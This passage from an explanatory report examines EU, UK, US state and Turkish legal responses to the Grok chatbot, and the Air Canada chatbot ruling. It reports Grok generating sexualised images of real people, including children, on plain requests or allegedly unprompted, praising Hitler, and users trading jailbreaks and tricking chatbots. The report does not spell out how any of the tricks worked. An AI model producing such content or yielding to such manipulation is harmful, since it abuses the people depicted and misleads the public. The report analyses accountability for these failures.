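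If X launched a critical feature without this assessment, it broke the law even if nobody misused the feature. The harm that followed doesn't prove that X skipped the assessment or did it carelessly. In its notice, the Commission says only that the risks "seem to have materialised".

A missing assessment is easy to prove, because the Commission can compare the date of the report with the date of the launch. Judging whether an assessment was good enough is harder. However, AI Forensics found that Grok produced sexualised images in response to plain requests. A tester who tried a few before launch would probably have found the problem within minutes, so an assessment that missed it would be hard to defend.

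Bellissens writes that X will have to produce a special report on Grok, but according to the Commission's notice, X had a duty to assess the risks before deployment. A report written now can't satisfy that duty, though it might prevent future harm.

The act doesn't define "critical impact", and the phrase is hard to apply to chatbots. The hateful posts of July 2025 followed a change to Grok's instructions, not a new feature. If every change to a bot's instructions needed a formal report, xAI would have had to write one before deleting the harmful lines. But if such changes never count, an operator can transform a bot's behaviour without any legal duty to assess the change first.

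The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a decision on Grok yet. It could impose measures on X in the meantime or, as Bellissens notes, accept commitments from the company. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. An earlier case suggests that a decision may take a long time. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included poor access to data for researchers, two years after opening that investigation.

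### Ofcom's investigation in the United Kingdom

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation two weeks before the Commission did. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) sets out X's duties under the Online Safety Act 2023. X must assess the risk of illegal content and quickly remove any it knows about. It must also take proportionate measures to stop users from encountering the most serious kinds, which include child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. As in the EU, a company must assess the risks of a significant change to its service before making it.

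The case covers X but not xAI, the company that built Grok. In January, Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI too, and had received a response from it on January 9. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Ofcom decided on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. The duties under investigation apply to services where users can encounter each other's content, such as X, but generally not to private chats with a bot. The same sexual image can therefore fall under these duties when Grok posts it in a thread, but not when Grok makes it in its own app.

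Besides asking for documents, Ofcom announced on February 17 a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok for February and March, in which its researchers would use Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices. This period overlaps with the one in which Fontana and colleagues were collecting sexualised images. An audit of this kind can show what an ordinary user could get from Grok in those weeks, but not what Grok would have done in early January, before X restricted the feature. Ofcom's case page gives no results from the audit.

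On May 15, X made commitments to Ofcom about illegal hate and terrorist content. According to Ofcom (2026), X will send performance data every quarter and block UK access to accounts it finds are run by a banned terrorist organisation. Figueiredo (2026), in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*, reports that these commitments are separate from the Grok case. They mainly concern how X handles reported content, so they are of little use against a bot's first hateful post.

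Ofcom narrowed the Grok investigation on October 14. While examining X's evidence, it had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. This fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case, and X fixed it immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then stopped investigating X's compliance with the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content, but it made no finding on that question and may return to it.

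The remaining investigation covers X's duties on illegal content, including child sexual abuse material. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will send X a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block a site. Ofcom promised another update by the end of 2026, but as of December 2 it hadn't changed the case page since October.

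### The American states' lawsuits

American officials started by sending letters to xAI. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) announced one on January 16, days after California opened an investigation. Thirty-five attorneys general also wrote jointly to xAI that month. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* lists their demands, which included action against users who had made illegal content and a setting to let every X user stop Grok from editing their content. Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico, which were in that group, each later sued.

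xAI is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) and is a subsidiary of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, SpaceXSI and X, and New Mexico also sued Musk personally.

All three suits rely on consumer protection law. A state can win such a case by showing that a company misled its customers, without proving who is responsible for each image. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* accuses SpaceX of advertising the safety of X and Grok while failing to stop Grok from sexualising people without their consent. Oregon makes similar claims, and its announcement, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), quotes Attorney General Dan Rayfield's charge that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards".

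**Weak safeguards.** Virginia's most specific evidence is Grok's published system prompt. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that, according to the state, the prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a child. Anyone can check this claim against the published prompt, but the wording alone doesn't show how many abusive images those lines caused. Measuring that would require an ablation like the one xAI ran in July 2025, and a court case could give Virginia the records it needs for one.

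Virginia says X's January statements about blocking revealing edits of real people were false or misleading, partly because people could still make such images through Grok's app and website. The court will have to decide whether X's wording would have led people to believe that the block also covered the app and website.

New Mexico's 83-page complaint contains the most serious claim about what the companies knew. According to *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026), the state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to making sexual images of children and of people who hadn't consented, even unprompted, and that management dismissed or ignored the warnings. Their timing is crucial because if they came before launch, the company released the feature knowing the danger, whereas if they came later,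 the case is about how slowly it reacted. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's announcement gives no dates for the warnings.

A former xAI engineer has separately accused the company of firing him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). This is also only an allegation, and his concerns may not be among the warnings New Mexico refers to. Emails and sworn testimony could show who warned whom and when.

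SpaceXSI responded to Virginia and Oregon in a press statement. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes its claim that people who tried to make such material were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company also said that it had acted promptly when some succeeded, and that it keeps testing and adjusting its protections.

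This answer doesn't fit the evidence that plain requests were enough. The disagreement may come partly from definitions, because the company's statement concerns explicit images, and the company might not count a picture of somebody in a bikini as explicit. Some users did work around the limits. Virginia itself alleges that people openly traded jailbreaks for making sexual images, and that the companies were slow to respond.

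Whether X acted "promptly" is also open to dispute. X took about a week to introduce its first restriction, and Grok posted millions of images in the meantime. Virginia argues that limiting the feature to paying users didn't stop the abuse but made it profitable.

Counting the new suits overstates how much independent evidence they add. Rankin notes that the Virginia and Oregon suits both rely heavily on investigative reporting, so their agreement with the press doesn't independently confirm it. New Mexico alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of adults and children who live in the state. Investigators could check those images one by one.

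The possible penalties depend on how a court counts violations. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation and New Mexico for $5,000. If a New Mexico court counted 50 images as separate violations, the penalty would be $250,000. If it instead counted a misleading statement once for each of 100,000 account holders, the penalty would be $500 million.

### Whether the user or the operator is responsible

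In its statement, SpaceXSI blames the people who gave Grok its instructions. The company, then still better known as xAI, had already taken that position to court in July 2026, when it sued a user. There is a reasonable argument for it. Someone who asks Grok to undress a classmate chooses the victim, knows that the classmate hasn't agreed and intends the result. Punishing such people could also prevent a lot of abuse, since many of the confirmed cases came from people who made repeated requests.

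The states reply that a request has no effect until a chatbot fulfils it. The operator decides what the bot will refuse, and only the operator can check a reply before the bot posts it. With one change, the operator can also prevent the same abuse by thousands of users, whereas prosecutors have to find each user separately. New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez argued in the state's announcement, quoted by Bot Mutiny, that technology companies can't expose families to "foreseeable harm" and then deny responsibility for their products.

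The staff warnings matter so much because they bear on what was foreseeable. A company might plausibly blame an attacker for a trick nobody had imagined, but it has a weaker excuse if its own testers had described the problem or if users needed no trick at all.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally protects a website from liability for content that somebody else provides. X can rely on this when a user uploads a fake image. Its protection is less clear when Grok makes the image from a user's photograph and request, because the law treats anyone who helps to create or develop content as a provider of it. The states can partly avoid this question by suing over what the companies said about safety.

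A court could hold a user liable for requesting an image and also hold the operator liable for misleading the public about its safeguards, so a judgment against one user wouldn't clear the company. The attorneys general treated both as responsible in January, when they asked xAI to punish users and to change Grok.

Some chatbot failures happen without any user misconduct. Grok, for example, brought up "white genocide" in answers to ordinary questions about baseball. New Mexico alleges that Grok could also produce sexual material unprompted. If the state proves this, the company can't blame those images on users who broke its rules.

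### The Air Canada ruling

One chatbot case has ended in a clear ruling on responsibility, and it involved no manipulation. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It linked to another page on the site, which said the airline didn't give the reduction after a trip. Moffatt flew and then applied, and Air Canada refused.

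British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, holding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also argued that the correct rule was on a linked page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one page over another.

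Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care, that its statement was false, that it hadn't taken reasonable care over its accuracy, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, so the ruling is only an example of how a judge might reason.

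Most people who manipulate a bot themselves would fail the requirement of reasonable reliance. The man who got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to offer him a car for a dollar could hardly claim that he believed the offer. But bystanders also see a public chatbot's answers. Suppose a prankster gets Marram Rail's bot to announce that the last train has been cancelled, and a passenger who sees the post pays for a taxi. The passenger didn't manipulate the bot and had good reason to trust the company's own account. Moffatt's case doesn't settle whether Marram would have to pay, because a court would also have to decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. Records of tests and repairs could then be evidence in the company's favour, or against it if it had ignored the results.

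### Turkey's order against Grok's posts

On July 9, 2025, a court in Ankara ordered some of Grok's posts blocked after prosecutors complained that the posts insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and others. The prosecutors relied on Turkey's internet law and cited a threat to public order. They also opened a criminal investigation. The posts appeared during the same incident in which Grok praised Hitler.

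The court order was binding, but it is little help in explaining why Grok failed, because a court can block a post without asking whether a user provoked it or an operator's update caused it.

The law behind the complaint is also open to a strong objection. It makes insulting Turkey's president a crime punishable by up to four years in prison, and critics accuse the government of using it to silence opponents. The government says the law is necessary to protect the dignity of the office. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* that a man's conviction under this law had violated his freedom of expression. The court's reasoning concerned a person's speech, and a chatbot has no right to freedom of expression, but blocking its posts can still affect people who want to read them or who asked for satire of a politician.

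An operator that receives such an order could hide the posts only in Turkey. It could also make the bot refuse to criticise any head of state, which would be simpler but would apply Turkey's restriction to users everywhere.
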